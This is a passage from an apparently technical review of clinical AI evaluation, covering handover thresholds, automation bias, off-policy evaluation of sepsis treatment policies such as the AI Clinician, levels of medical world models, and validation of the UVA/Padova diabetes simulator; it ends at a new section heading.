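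The system applies this rule to its stated chance of error, but the harm to patients depends on the true chance. Suppose the stated chance is 1% and the true chance is 5%. The system acts alone with an expected loss of 1 unit, but the actual average loss is 5. Handing over would have meant a loss of 2, so the mistake adds 3 units per case, or 3,000 over 1,000 cases. If the stated chance is 5% and the true chance is 1%, the system hands over at a loss of 2 instead of 1, which adds only 1 unit per case. At the extremes, overconfidence can add 98 units of loss to a case and excessive caution only 2.

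Showing that a system meets the threshold for acting alone takes a lot of data, and it takes more when an error could do more harm. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 2%, a hospital needs about 150 error-free cases. Forty error-free cases would rule out only error rates above about 7%. If an error does 10,000 units of harm, the threshold drops to 0.02% and the test requires about 15,000 error-free cases.

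Gathering information can be better than either acting or handing the case over immediately. Suppose the chance of error is 5%, and the losses are 100 for an error, 2 for handing over and 0.5 for a blood test. For 90% of patients, the test result lowers the chance of error to 0.5%, and the system acts. For the rest, it raises the chance to 45.5%, and the system hands over. The average loss is 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.15, compared with 2 for handing over immediately and 5 for acting immediately.

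### The person who takes over

Setting the handover cost at 2 assumes that the doctor is attentive, available and willing to disagree. Zhao points out that doctors may accept, change, delay or ignore a recommendation, so an evaluation has to cover how people and the system behave together. Even an accurate model can cause harm through automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice.

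In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. A doctor who sees the system's answer first is therefore a weaker safeguard than one who judges the case independently.

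Frequent requests for help also cause alert fatigue. In a 2017 study of primary-care clinicians, Ancker and colleagues found the likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder in the same visit. The theorems on asking for help limit the number of questions, but they assume the mentor's answers stay equally good however many questions are asked. In a hospital, lowering the threshold for handing decisions to clinicians may make each handover less useful.

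A handover can also come too late. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. US investigators found that its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the system alerted the operator only 0.2 seconds before. The operator had been looking at a phone, but even an attentive driver could not have stopped in the time left after the alert. A system that relies on a person has to request help early enough for that person to understand the problem and act.

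Waiting for a person can itself cause harm. Kumar and colleagues (2006) found that survival from septic shock fell by about 7.6 percentage points with each hour's delay in giving antibiotics. If a death counts as 100 units of harm and handing over a case counts as 2, an hour's delay adds 7.6 units, and the threshold for acting alone rises to 9.6%. In a much larger study of New York hospitals, Seymour and colleagues (2017) found that the odds of death rose by only about 4% per hour. At the death rate in their study, that is less than one percentage point, so the threshold would stay below 3%. Both studies were observational, so confounding may affect either figure.

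Zhao therefore recommends recording response times, overrides and how cases reach more senior staff, as well as the model's accuracy. These records would let a hospital replace the assumed cost of 2 with a measured one.

### Tying authority to recovery

The abstention rule depends on an error rate that may be impossible to verify. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, propose a further condition for machines that act physically on patients, such as surgical and rehabilitation robots. In their November article, competence is necessary, but the authority a machine receives also depends on whether people can recover from its plausible failures. They consider four properties:

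- Detectability: whether someone or something notices the failure.
- Interruptibility: whether the action can stop partway.
- Reversibility: whether doctors can undo the harm or compensate for it with treatment.
- Boundedness: whether the possible harm has a limit.

A machine that fails these criteria needs a narrower role or a new design, or the hospital should refuse to authorise it. Liu and Liu also hold that people should have control at points where they can still change the outcome. Giving an operator 0.2 seconds to react would not meet that standard.

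When a pump controls a drip of the shock drug, a blood-pressure monitor can detect some failures, a nurse can stop the pump, and a mechanical limit can cap the rate. But stopping the drip does not remove the drug already in the body. At the clearance rate of 0.5 per hour used earlier, half of it remains after 1.4 hours. If failing kidneys halve that rate, this takes 2.8 hours. So perhaps the same pump should have less authority when the patient's kidneys are failing, even if its error rate is identical. Perhaps it should have even less over a single large injection, because nobody can interrupt the injection once it is in the vein.

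Engineers can test some of these properties without endangering patients, for example by making the pump fail while it is connected to a mannequin, which is an advantage over waiting for thousands of perfect cases. But the proposal is conceptual, and Liu and Liu acknowledge that it needs empirical validation. Engineers can also misjudge recoverability, since a monitor may miss a kind of failure that nobody anticipated. Small reversible actions can also add up. In Zhao's example, decisions about scarce care are reversible for one person but produce lasting inequality over time.

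## Judging a treatment policy from past records

A hospital deciding how much authority to give a treatment policy needs to know how many patients would survive under it, but its records come from doctors who followed their own judgement. Off-policy evaluation means trying to estimate from such records how well a different policy would do. An analyst can reweight real patients, simulate the policy in a model, or combine the two. The shock archive is simple enough to try each method on the policy "always give the high dose".

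### Reweighting the patients who match

Importance sampling uses the patients whose treatment agrees with the new policy, and lets each of them stand in for similar patients who received something else. If b(a | s) is the probability that doctors choose action a in state s, and π(a | s) is the probability under the new policy, a patient's weight is

w = π(a | s) ÷ b(a | s)

and the estimated value of the new policy is

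(1/N) × Σ w × R

where N is the number of patients and R is the outcome, here 1 for survival and 0 for death.

The 9,960 patients on the standard dose get a weight of zero. Doctors gave the high dose to 30 of the 3,030 mild cases, so each of those patients has a weight of 101. They gave it to ten of the 6,970 severe cases, so each of those has a weight of 697. The estimate is (29 × 101 + 7 × 697) ÷ 10,000, or 78.1%, the same as the earlier figure corrected for severity. An analyst who ignored severity would give all 40 patients a weight of 250 and get 90%.

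Like CaMeWM, this method needs records of every confounder and support for each action. It also needs b, the probability of each choice doctors made, which analysts have to estimate because doctors do not record it.

Even with the right weights, the result depends on very few people. If one of the three severe patients who died on the high dose had lived, the estimate would rise by seven points to 85%, above the standard dose. The effective sample size measures this dependence:

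(Σ w)² ÷ Σ w²

By this formula, the 40 high-dose patients are equivalent to about 19 equally weighted patients. Some researchers instead count every patient with a non-zero weight, which would give 40 here, so readers need the definition to interpret a reported figure.

### Adding a model

Model-based evaluation simulates the new policy with a model trained on the records and averages the predicted outcomes. Its estimates vary less from one sample to the next, but errors in the model carry over into them. If the model predicts that 95% of all patients would survive on the high dose, the estimate for giving everyone that dose is 95%, whether or not that prediction is right.

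Doubly robust evaluation corrects the model with real outcomes. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, give the form for a single decision:

V̂(s) + w × (r − R̂(s, a))

Here V̂(s) is the model's prediction under the new policy, R̂(s, a) is its prediction for the treatment the patient actually received, and r is what happened. The analyst averages this over all patients. The result is right if either the model or the weights are right:

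| Model's prediction for the high dose | Weights | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 95% for everyone (wrong) | 101 and 697 (right) | 78.1% |
| 96.7% if mild, 70% if severe (right) | 250 for everyone (wrong) | 78.1% |
| 95% for everyone (wrong) | 250 for everyone (wrong) | 90.0% |

If nobody recorded severity, the model and the weights are both wrong, as in the last row. The weights also remain large, so the outcome of one severe case can still move the estimate by seven points.

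### Several decisions in a row

Doctors adjust treatment for shock every few hours, so a patient's weight is the product of the weights for each decision. Suppose the policy requires the high dose twice in a row, and doctors choose it 0.4% of the time, independently on each occasion. The chance of two high doses is 0.004², so 10,000 records would contain 0.16 matching patients on average.

About 85% of such archives would contain no match. In an archive with one match, that patient's weight would be 62,500, and if the patient lived, the estimated survival rate would be 625%. Such absurd estimates average out to the right survival rate over many archives, but the hospital has only one archive to work from.

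Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of N, which keeps the estimate between 0% and 100%. This introduces bias, which shrinks as data accumulate. If only one patient's treatment matched the policy and that patient survived, the estimate would be 100%.

Doctors' successive choices are related, since one who gives a high dose at noon will often continue it at four o'clock. Even so, few patients receive the treatment a policy recommends at every step. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, trained a policy on the records of patients with sepsis, life-threatening organ failure caused by infection. Every four hours, the policy chose among 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressor. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had received the recommended treatment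 at every step. Their stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched the treatment of only 167 patients.

The evaluation methods disagreed about this policy. Unweighted estimates were wrong by many orders of magnitude. The model-based estimate was stable but implied that nobody would die. A weighted doubly robust method rated the policy above the doctors' decisions, but that advantage disappeared under weighted importance sampling, which uses no model. Under that last method, never giving either drug appeared to be the best policy.

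### Why withholding treatment can score well

Gottesman and colleagues also found learned policies that recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors treat these patients aggressively and many die anyway, so treatment is associated with poor outcomes in the records. Because the records contain almost no very sick patients who went untreated, the algorithm rates withholding treatment as possibly better.

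Evaluation can then hide the mistake. A policy might copy the doctors in mild cases and give no drug in severe ones. Every severe patient in the shock archive received the drug, so all 6,970 get a weight of zero. The 3,030 mild patients each get a weight of 1, and 98% of them survived. Weighted importance sampling therefore estimates the policy's survival rate at 98%. If every severe patient died without the drug, the true rate would be about 30%.

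The effective sample size, 3,030 patients, is too large to indicate a problem. A better check is the average weight, which should be close to 1 when the records cover the treatments the policy would choose. Here it is 0.30 because 70% of the patients have dropped out of the calculation.

*Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) describes the same danger in sepsis, where most of the negative rewards come from deaths and a policy of withholding treatment removes those deaths from the score. The paper deliberately uses no statistical off-policy evaluation.

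### The AI Clinician

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues introduced the AI Clinician, the best-known attempt to learn treatment from records. They trained the program on 80% of 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston hospital. They cut each record into four-hour steps, sorted the steps into 750 patient states, and let the program choose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. The program gained 100 points if the patient survived and lost 100 if the patient died. To keep it close to known practice, they excluded transitions seen fewer than five times.

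The team built 500 versions, selected the one with the highest lower confidence limit under weighted importance sampling, and evaluated it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units. The doctors' policy scored 56.9 and the program's 84.5. On average the program recommended less fluid and more vasopressor, which patients would have received 30% of the time instead of 17%. The team concluded that the program's choices were on average reliably more valuable than the doctors'.

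A formula from Gottesman and colleagues gives a rough idea of what those scores mean:

score ≈ γᵀ × 100 × (1 − 2m)

where m is mortality, T is the number of steps and γ is the discount factor, 0.99 in this case. If patients' records average 14 steps, the doctors' score corresponds to a mortality of about 17%, close to the 16.4% who died in hospital. The program's score corresponds to about 1%. Komorowski and colleagues themselves noted that attempts to develop new sepsis treatments over the previous 10 to 15 years had uniformly failed, so an improvement this large is a reason to suspect the estimate.

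One possible weakness is that few patients match. The team evaluated a softened policy that took the recommended action 99% of the time and split the remaining 1% among the other 24 actions. This keeps every patient in the calculation, but one mismatch divides a patient's weight by roughly 2,400, other things being equal. Most of the weight therefore goes to patients whose treatment matched the policy almost throughout.

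The team also reported that mortality was lowest among patients who received the recommended doses and rose as the doses given moved further from the recommendation. Months earlier, Gottesman and colleagues had shown that this pattern is weak evidence that a policy is good. They drew the same graph for their own policy, for random doses and for no treatment, and found a similar U-shaped curve each time. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, and most of the doses a policy could recommend were tiny compared with the largest ones doctors gave. The distance from the recommendation therefore mostly measured how sick the patient was. Komorowski and two other creators of the AI Clinician were among Gottesman's co-authors.

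### Objections and replies

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) challenged the result in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Their arguments appear here as the AI Clinician's developers reported them in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019).

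The most serious objection was that a policy of giving no drugs outscored the doctors in most runs, and that the flaw behind this result could also have inflated the AI Clinician's score. The developers replied that the no-drug score reflects only the healthiest patients, who needed no drugs. The AI Clinician recommends more vasopressor than doctors give, so they argued that it could not benefit from the same bias.

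The reply answers only part of the objection. It shows that the AI Clinician's score does not come mainly from untreated patients, but patients whose treatment matches a policy that uses more drugs can be unusual in other ways. For example, the 25 matching patients in the earlier study had very short stays.

The developers also defended their model of how patients change by using it to simulate the doctors' own policy. The model predicted a mortality of 22.47%, against 22.5% in the data. This is good evidence that it reproduces ordinary care, but it does not test the model under the different doses the program recommends. The developers added that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time. In the other 237, the recommendation would fail the 5% rule that CaMeWM uses for tumour treatments.

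Some of the criticism was weaker. Jeter and colleagues tried to reproduce the work with a different model and only 5,366 patients. All of these patients had received both drugs, so the attempt left out the decision whether to start a drug at all. Jeter and colleagues also showed a single patient whose blood pressure had stayed very low for hours, but the developers reasonably called this patient an outlier.

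The developers said that the AI Clinician was "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients and needed prospective testing first. Later work examined specific hazards and the doctors who would use the program. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defined four clinical hazards in sepsis treatment as part of a safety assessment of the program. Such a test is meant to find particular dangerous decisions that an average score can hide.

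In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a 2025 study with simulated patients, physicians changed their prescriptions in 105 of 228 trials (46%) after seeing an AI suggestion. Their initial prescriptions also varied widely, even though they had the same information. An off-policy estimate that assumes physicians always follow the program therefore does not describe the care that patients would receive. Neither study measured whether real patients survived more often when treated on the AI Clinician's advice.

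### How the time step changes the answer

Choices made before training can matter as much as the evaluation method. When Gottesman and colleagues re-sorted the same records into 100 patient states using four new random starting points, the resulting policies matched the original one on only 26% of treatment choices. *Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare* reports that changing the time step, inputs, reward or random seed can also significantly change a learned sepsis policy.

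The time step is a particular concern because medical events happen at irregular times. Suppose a nurse finds high blood sugar at 1 p.m. and raises the insulin at 1:10. A developer using four-hour steps puts both events in the window from noon to 4 p.m. To avoid giving the program information recorded after a decision, the developer pairs each action with readings from the previous window. The program then learns that the nurse raised the insulin because of the morning's readings, and that high blood sugar followed. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reports that, in real intensive care records, this preparation reversed the apparent order of more than 70% of such pairs within the same window. Averaging the readings in a window can also hide dangerous values, since 2.5 and 9.5 mmol/L average to a healthy 6.

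Frost and colleagues then measured the effect on 30 virtual patients in a diabetes simulator, where they could test every policy safely. They made the time between decisions irregular and used a trained program to stand in for a competent doctor and generate records. They trained three learning algorithms on the records with their original timing and on versions resampled to steps of 10 minutes, two hours and four hours.

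With the original timing, the two algorithms designed to improve on the records did better than the simulated doctor. With four-hour steps, all three algorithms did worse than the doctor, and their performance fell by up to 60%. Frost and colleagues' retrospective evaluation did not reveal the problem. They used fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a model to predict a policy's total future reward. Its predictions were reasonably accurate on records with the original timing, but on records with two-hour or four-hour steps it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as the policies achieved.

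The evaluation failed because it used the same distorted records as the training. The result is relevant to sepsis because the AI Clinician also used four-hour steps, which its developers called "quite coarse". The size of the effect may differ, however, because the simulator tracks fewer measurements than an intensive care unit and its decision times were random, whereas real doctors act sooner when a patient gets worse.

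### A policy that usually defers

Estimates are more reliable for a policy that seldom departs from what doctors do. In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied loop diuretics, which help the kidneys remove excess fluid, using records of 36,570 hospital stays by patients who needed extra oxygen. Their policy decided once a day whether to give the drug. They trained it on admissions from 2015 to 2018 and evaluated it on 6,805 from 2019.

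The policy sorted patients into 60 states. In 36 of these, the choice made little difference to the predicted outcome, so the policy left it to the doctors. In 22 it recommended what most doctors already did. In the remaining two it always recommended the drug, which doctors had given only about a third of the time.

Deferring helps the evaluation because a patient's weight stays at 1 wherever the policy copies the doctors' probabilities. With deferral, the effective sample size was 3,168 of 6,805 stays. When Lee and colleagues removed it, no policy reached an effective sample size of 10% of the validation data, so they had no usable policy to evaluate.

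| Test group | Estimated mortality, doctors | Estimated mortality, policy | Reduction in points (95% interval) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 6,805 stays | 6.2% | 5.7% | 0.52 (−0.03 to 1.05) | 3,168 |
| 2,152 stays that included either of the two disputed states | 3.8% | 2.2% | 1.58 (0.38 to 2.75) | 550 |

The overall interval just includes zero. The result for the disputed states is statistically stronger but more vulnerable to confounding. The patients in those states were slightly older and had mild kidney impairment. Lee and colleagues suggest this may explain the doctors' reluctance, and they treat their estimate as a preliminary step towards a prospective study.

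### When to start vasopressin

A more ambitious policy concerns vasopressin, which doctors may add when a first drug, norepinephrine, does not raise blood pressure enough. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, JAMA, 2025) used the records of 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals. The researchers trained a rule for deciding each hour whether to start vasopressin on 3,608 patients in California, then evaluated it on other patients, including 10,217 from three outside datasets.

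In the outside datasets, the rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, while doctors started it in 31%. The rule would also have started it when patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine. Under weighted importance sampling, the rule scored 31 points higher than the doctors (95% interval 15 to 52). In a separate analysis, the odds of death in hospital were 19% lower when treatment agreed with the rule (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91).

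The number of hospitals is a real strength, but several checks weaken the finding:

- Among 2,362 patients for whom both the rule and the doctors started vasopressin, only 338 (14%) received it in the hour the rule recommended.
- On the 628 California patients kept out of training, the rule's advantage was 15 points with an interval from −48 to 129.
- The results were no longer statistically significant with two-hour steps or with equal weights for the parts of the reward.
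- A hidden factor that changed both the chance of following the rule and the risk of death by a ratio of 1.46 could explain the whole association. The data did not include the source of the infection or the time when doctors brought it under control.

The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review for intensive care doctors, adds that the training method could choose, without penalty, actions nobody had taken in a given state. It also questions the reward, which gave one point for each hour survived and subtracted 20 for death. On those terms alone, a patient who leaves intensive care after 24 hours scores the same as one who dies there after 44. The reviewer, Hrishee Vaidya, also co-wrote the simulated trial on time steps, and supports testing such a program on patients with a human checking its decisions.

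Randomised trials suggest a smaller benefit. *ABC’S of AI* cites a pooled relative risk of death of 0.95 for drugs of this type, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04, and advises caution about the JAMA result. Those trials did not test this rule, and better timing might help more than just giving the drug. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes a randomised trial in 13 hospitals that bears directly on timing. It compares a lower and a higher threshold for starting vasopressin.

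### Using records to reject a policy

Records are more useful for rejecting policies than for approving them. A hospital can reject a policy of always giving the high dose because the estimate depends on 40 patients and one death moves it by seven points. It can also reject a policy of withholding drugs in severe cases because the average weight shows that most patients are missing from the records. Neither rejection proves that the policy would do harm.

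An evaluation method can also fail. If it scores "never treat" or "choose at random" above the doctors, the hospital should distrust it before looking at the score of the policy it cares about. Zhao recommends reporting several estimators along with the effective sample size, but warns that estimators that agree still depend on the assumptions they share. For example, if nobody recorded severity, all three families of methods would estimate 90% survival on the high dose.

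Gottesman and colleagues argue that ignoring the records would also be wrong, because it would be like telling doctors to learn nothing from their colleagues. They suggest a more modest approach, using programs to identify the best of the decisions doctors already make and small changes worth exploring. But of the 50 healthcare studies from 2016 to 2026 that Frost and colleagues reviewed, only three tested their policies in a prospective human trial, while 45 relied only on retrospective evaluation and two used a simulated environment.

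## The clinical evidence, from simulated patients to trials

Of those 50 studies, 45 stopped at retrospective evaluation, in which no patient receives a dose the program chose. Descriptions of medical world models can obscure this, because they explain what a model can do and leave readers to assume that somebody has checked the results.

### Four levels of capability

*Beyond Generative AI* (Qazi, Nadeem and Yaqub, 2025) sorts medical world models into four levels by what they can do. Fan and colleagues' July 2026 review matches each level to the minimum evidence its claims require. Each level also needs the evidence for the levels below it.

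| Level | What the model does | Example of a claim | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Predicts how a patient's state will change under usual care | Blood pressure will be 70 in an hour | Tests on later patients at other sites, and calibration at each time horizon |
| L2 | Predicts the next state for a specified action | On the high dose, it will be 75 | Tests that forecasts respond to the action, and in the known direction |
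| L3 | Compares outcomes under different actions | This patient has a better chance on the high dose | A causal question fixed in advance, checks of support, sensitivity analysis and comparison with randomised trials |
| L4 | Plans a sequence of actions | Following the plan saves lives safely | A structured safety argument, staged tests on new patients and monitoring after release |

At L3, the model runs rollouts under each dose and compares average survival. Suppose 60% of patients are stable an hour after starting the high dose. If everyone stays on it, 95% of the stable patients and 60% of the unstable ones survive, so overall survival is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 81%. Statisticians call this step-by-step calculation the g-formula, and a world model approximates it by simulating many patients. The result is right only if those percentages would still hold if a hospital gave everyone the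 high dose. If doctors in the data continued it only in unstable patients they expected to recover, the 60% survival rate for unstable patients is too high, and the rollouts repeat the error.

An L4 planner looks for the doses with the highest expected reward, subject to a limit on the probability of a dangerous state. It uses the model to calculate both the reward and the probability. If the model's estimate for dangerously high blood pressure is 1% when the true probability is 10%, the plan will pass a check against a 2% limit.

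Several audits in the review show that even the lower levels need checking. One tested whether the patient's own history improved forecasts from breast scans compared with a population average, and the interval for the improvement included zero. Another found that recording later diagnoses as of the time of admission had substantially inflated a model's measured performance.

In an L2 audit of 945,707 hours of intensive care, changing a single ventilator setting changed the predicted next state less than switching to the full set of settings recorded for a comparable patient. Some parts of a treatment always occur together in the records, so a model has no evidence of what each does alone.

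### Six rungs of evidence

The levels describe functions, so a model can reach L3 without good evidence behind it. Zhao's evidence ladder, published in September 2026, tracks the evidence instead. It gives a question and typical evidence for each rung but does not state what passing the rung permits, so the last column gives what a positive answer would reasonably justify.

| Rung | Question | Typical evidence | What a pass justifies |
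|---|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Is the decision problem faithful to clinical practice? | Review by the people affected, and reasons for the chosen states, actions and reward | Examining the records |
| Identification | Can the records support the comparison? | Checks of coverage, confounding, missing data and timing | Estimating the policy's value |
| Estimation | Does the policy improve expected outcomes? | Several off-policy estimators, uncertainty and simple baselines | Calling the policy a candidate |
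| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | Subgroups, sensitivity analysis and worst cases | Running the system silently on new patients |
| Prospective study | Does it help in real care? | Silent trials, randomisation and controlled release | Use in the role and setting tested |
| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last? | Monitoring, repeated audits and a response to change | Continued use |

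The effect of doubling the high dose cannot be identified from the shock archive, because the archive contains no cases in which that dose was given. The AI Clinician's 2018 result belongs at the estimation level.

Passing a higher level of evaluation does not make up for failing a lower one. If developers reward a policy for raising blood pressure, a well-run trial may confirm that it does so while more patients die. The trial would reveal this fault in the formulation only if it also counted deaths.

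Evidence also applies only to the role in which a model was tested. Showing that a dosing program helps when doctors can override it does not show that it works as an automatic controller. Zhao recommends that every study state the highest rung it reached.

### Fourteen studies

Fan and colleagues searched four databases in July 2026 and screened 1,455 records after removing duplicates. Only 14 studies met their definition, which required testing a learned model of how a medical state changes over time, rather than one that predicts a single outcome. More than half were available as preprints. They partly automated the screening and did not search exhaustively, so 14 is a rough count.

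Most current work is retrospective, limited to one task or preclinical. Of the ten representative models the review compares, one is at L1, seven are at L2, two are at L3 and none is at L4. None has evidence that it improved patient outcomes. In one L2 model, the "action" is the angle from which a machine takes a chest X-ray, not a treatment.

Some L4 systems exist for robotic ultrasound. One planner guided a probe to the right view of the carotid artery in 83% of attempts on volunteers, close to its 86% on recorded scans. This task suits learned planning because the result appears within seconds and a wrong view does little harm, so the robot can try again.

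Data from a past trial are often the closest substitute for testing a drug on new patients. The review describes HealthFormer, a model of long-term health measurements that predicted how individuals changed over six months in a nutrition trial held out from its training. This is a stronger test than matching ordinary records because researchers assigned the diets, but it covers only the interventions in that trial.

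### The diabetes simulator

The strongest success comes from an older type of model, whose equations people wrote by hand. In type 1 diabetes, the body stops making insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. Too little insulin damages organs over many years, while too much can kill within hours. An artificial pancreas connects a glucose sensor to an insulin pump through a program that keeps adjusting the dose, so an error in the program could be fatal.

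Engineers at the universities of Virginia and Padova built a simulator for testing such programs. Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues (2009), in *In Silico Preclinical Trials*, describe its main parts as a set of virtual patients, a simulated sensor and a simulated pump. Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014), in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, give the equations. They track glucose in the blood and fast-responding tissues (G₁) and in slower tissues such as muscle (G₂):

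change in G₁ = liver output + absorption from food − use by the brain and red blood cells − loss in urine − k₁G₁ + k₂G₂

change in G₂ = k₁G₁ − k₂G₂ − use driven by insulin

The k terms move glucose between the two compartments. The last term in the second equation is

(V₀ + V₁X) × G₂ ÷ (K + G₂)

where X is the delayed effect of insulin. More insulin raises the maximum rate at which tissues use glucose, and the rate levels off as glucose rises. Further equations describe the stomach, the liver and the slow passage of insulin from under the skin into the blood.

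The original model has 26 adjustable parameters, and each set of values defines one virtual patient. The simulator has 300 virtual patients, divided equally among adults, adolescents and children. The developers drew the values from a joint distribution so that each patient would have a realistic combination of them.

The developers took that distribution from people without diabetes because they had no reliable one for patients. They kept the variation between people but changed some averages, for example by raising the liver's average glucose output. *In Silico Testing of Artificial Pancreas and New Type 1 Diabetes Treatments* (Visentin, 2016) reports that the original sample was 204 healthy people.

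The simulated sensor's errors are realistic. A real sensor that reads too high now will probably still read too high a few minutes later, so adding independent random noise would make the test too easy. Kovatchev and colleagues compared simulated errors with those of 56 sensors worn by 28 patients. Errors larger than 20 mg/dl made up 8.7% of the real readings and 8.6% of the simulated ones.

The simulator can also run experiments that would be too dangerous to run on people. In one, the pump jams at full speed and delivers its entire reservoir of 300 units. A virtual patient who is unusually sensitive to insulin falls from 110 mg/dl to 70, the threshold for low blood sugar, in 37.5 minutes. One with low sensitivity takes more than two hours to reach the same level. Engineers can use these times to decide how quickly an alarm must sound.

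### A narrow acceptance

In January 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials in preclinical tests of artificial-pancreas programs. In April it approved a human trial of one such program on the basis of simulated tests alone. Kovatchev and colleagues stressed that simulation was "only a prerequisite to, but not a substitute for, clinical trials", and that the simulator did not have an FDA approval label.

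Later writers have been less careful. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* tests a learned insulin controller on 20 simulated patients and describes the simulator as FDA-approved, with extremely high clinical reliability. The FDA's acceptance of the simulator lets a developer skip an animal study, but it does not show that any particular controller is safe for people.

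Fan and colleagues cite the simulator as a precedent for models that gain a regulatory role after extensive validation against clinical data, but its early validation was more modest. The 2009 article lists three checks, which compared the virtual patients with the real spread of responses to insulin, glucose readings from children in a trial, and readings from adults with deliberately induced low blood sugar. But Visentin wrote that when his project began, years after the FDA's decision, nobody had validated the simulator against clinical data. He may have meant that nobody had given virtual and real patients the same meals and insulin and compared the results.

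Visentin's project did this with 96 glucose recordings from 24 patients, taken after dinner and breakfast on two occasions. He judged the virtual adults in the 2013 version representative of real adults of similar age. According to *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system*, the 2008 simulator underestimated low blood sugar, which is a more immediate danger than high blood sugar. Dalla Man and colleagues had already corrected this in the 2013 version by making insulin act more strongly at low glucose levels and adding glucagon, a hormone that raises blood sugar.

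Both versions were also limited to a single meal. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* explains that a given meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast and dinner, although insulin sensitivity varies during the day. Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues (2018) extended the simulator to a full day in *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal*. The version that the FDA accepted could not have fairly tested a controller that adapts over weeks.

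### What happened in people

In *Multinational Study of Subcutaneous Model-Predictive Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes Mellitus* (2010), Kovatchev, Cobelli and colleagues compared automatic control with the usual pump treatment in 20 adults under hospital supervision. Automatic control raised overnight time in the target range from 64% to 78% and cut episodes of low blood sugar from 23 to 5.

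Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) then ran a randomised trial with 168 people at home, reported in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*. Time in range rose from 61% to 71% with automatic control and stayed at 59% in the comparison group. After a pump failure, one person using the system developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin.

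These trials tested controllers, so they support the simulator only indirectly. A more direct test compares its predictions with the same person's results under both treatments. *Validation of the UVA Simulation Replay Methodology Using Clinical Data* ran this test on a newer method, which builds a simulator from each person's own recordings. The data came from a randomised crossover trial, in which every participant used two kinds of automatic insulin control, one after the other. The researchers built 64 simulators, each from one person's data on one kind of control, and used each one to simulate the other kind. They report that the method could reproduce the trial.

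Crossover trials work in diabetes because blood sugar recovers within hours and a sensor measures it every few minutes. A patient with shock, however, may die on the standard dose before they can try the high one. The diabetes simulator is therefore a precedent for a part of medicine where treatments are unusually easy to test.

### Learned systems that reached patients

*Optimized Glycemic Control of Type 2 Diabetes with Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes RL-DITR, a rare example of a treatment policy that was trained inside a learned patient model and then used with real patients. The patient model learns from hospital records how blood sugar responds to insulin, and the policy learns from both the model's simulations and doctors' past doses.

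The team tested the system in stages. When tested on patient records, its doses differed from the doctors' by an average of 1.10 units, a measure of agreement rather than benefit. In a blinded review, experts preferred its treatment plans to those of junior and mid-level doctors. Then 16 hospital patients received insulin on its advice. Their average blood sugar fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L (about 200 to 155 mg/dl), and none had severe low blood sugar.

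The trial had no comparison group. Patients admitted with high blood sugar usually improve on insulin and a hospital diet, so the fall in blood sugar cannot be credited to the program. The trial does show that the system could work on a ward.

*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of another insulin system. The trial assigned 149 hospital patients to doses guided by either a machine-learning system or doctors. Blood sugar was in range about 76% of the time with the system and 74% with doctors, which met the trial's standard for being no worse. This is much better evidence than a fall in blood sugar in a single group, although the trial measured blood sugar during a hospital stay and not later complications.

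The largest randomised results come from systems that read images. In Sweden's MASAI trial, about 106,000 women had breast screening with or without AI support. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Results in 2026 showed that 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women appeared between screenings with AI, compared with 1.76 without it, so the lower workload did not lead to more missed cancers. But the system only had to estimate whether a cancer was present, not predict what a treatment would do.

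### The sepsis alarm

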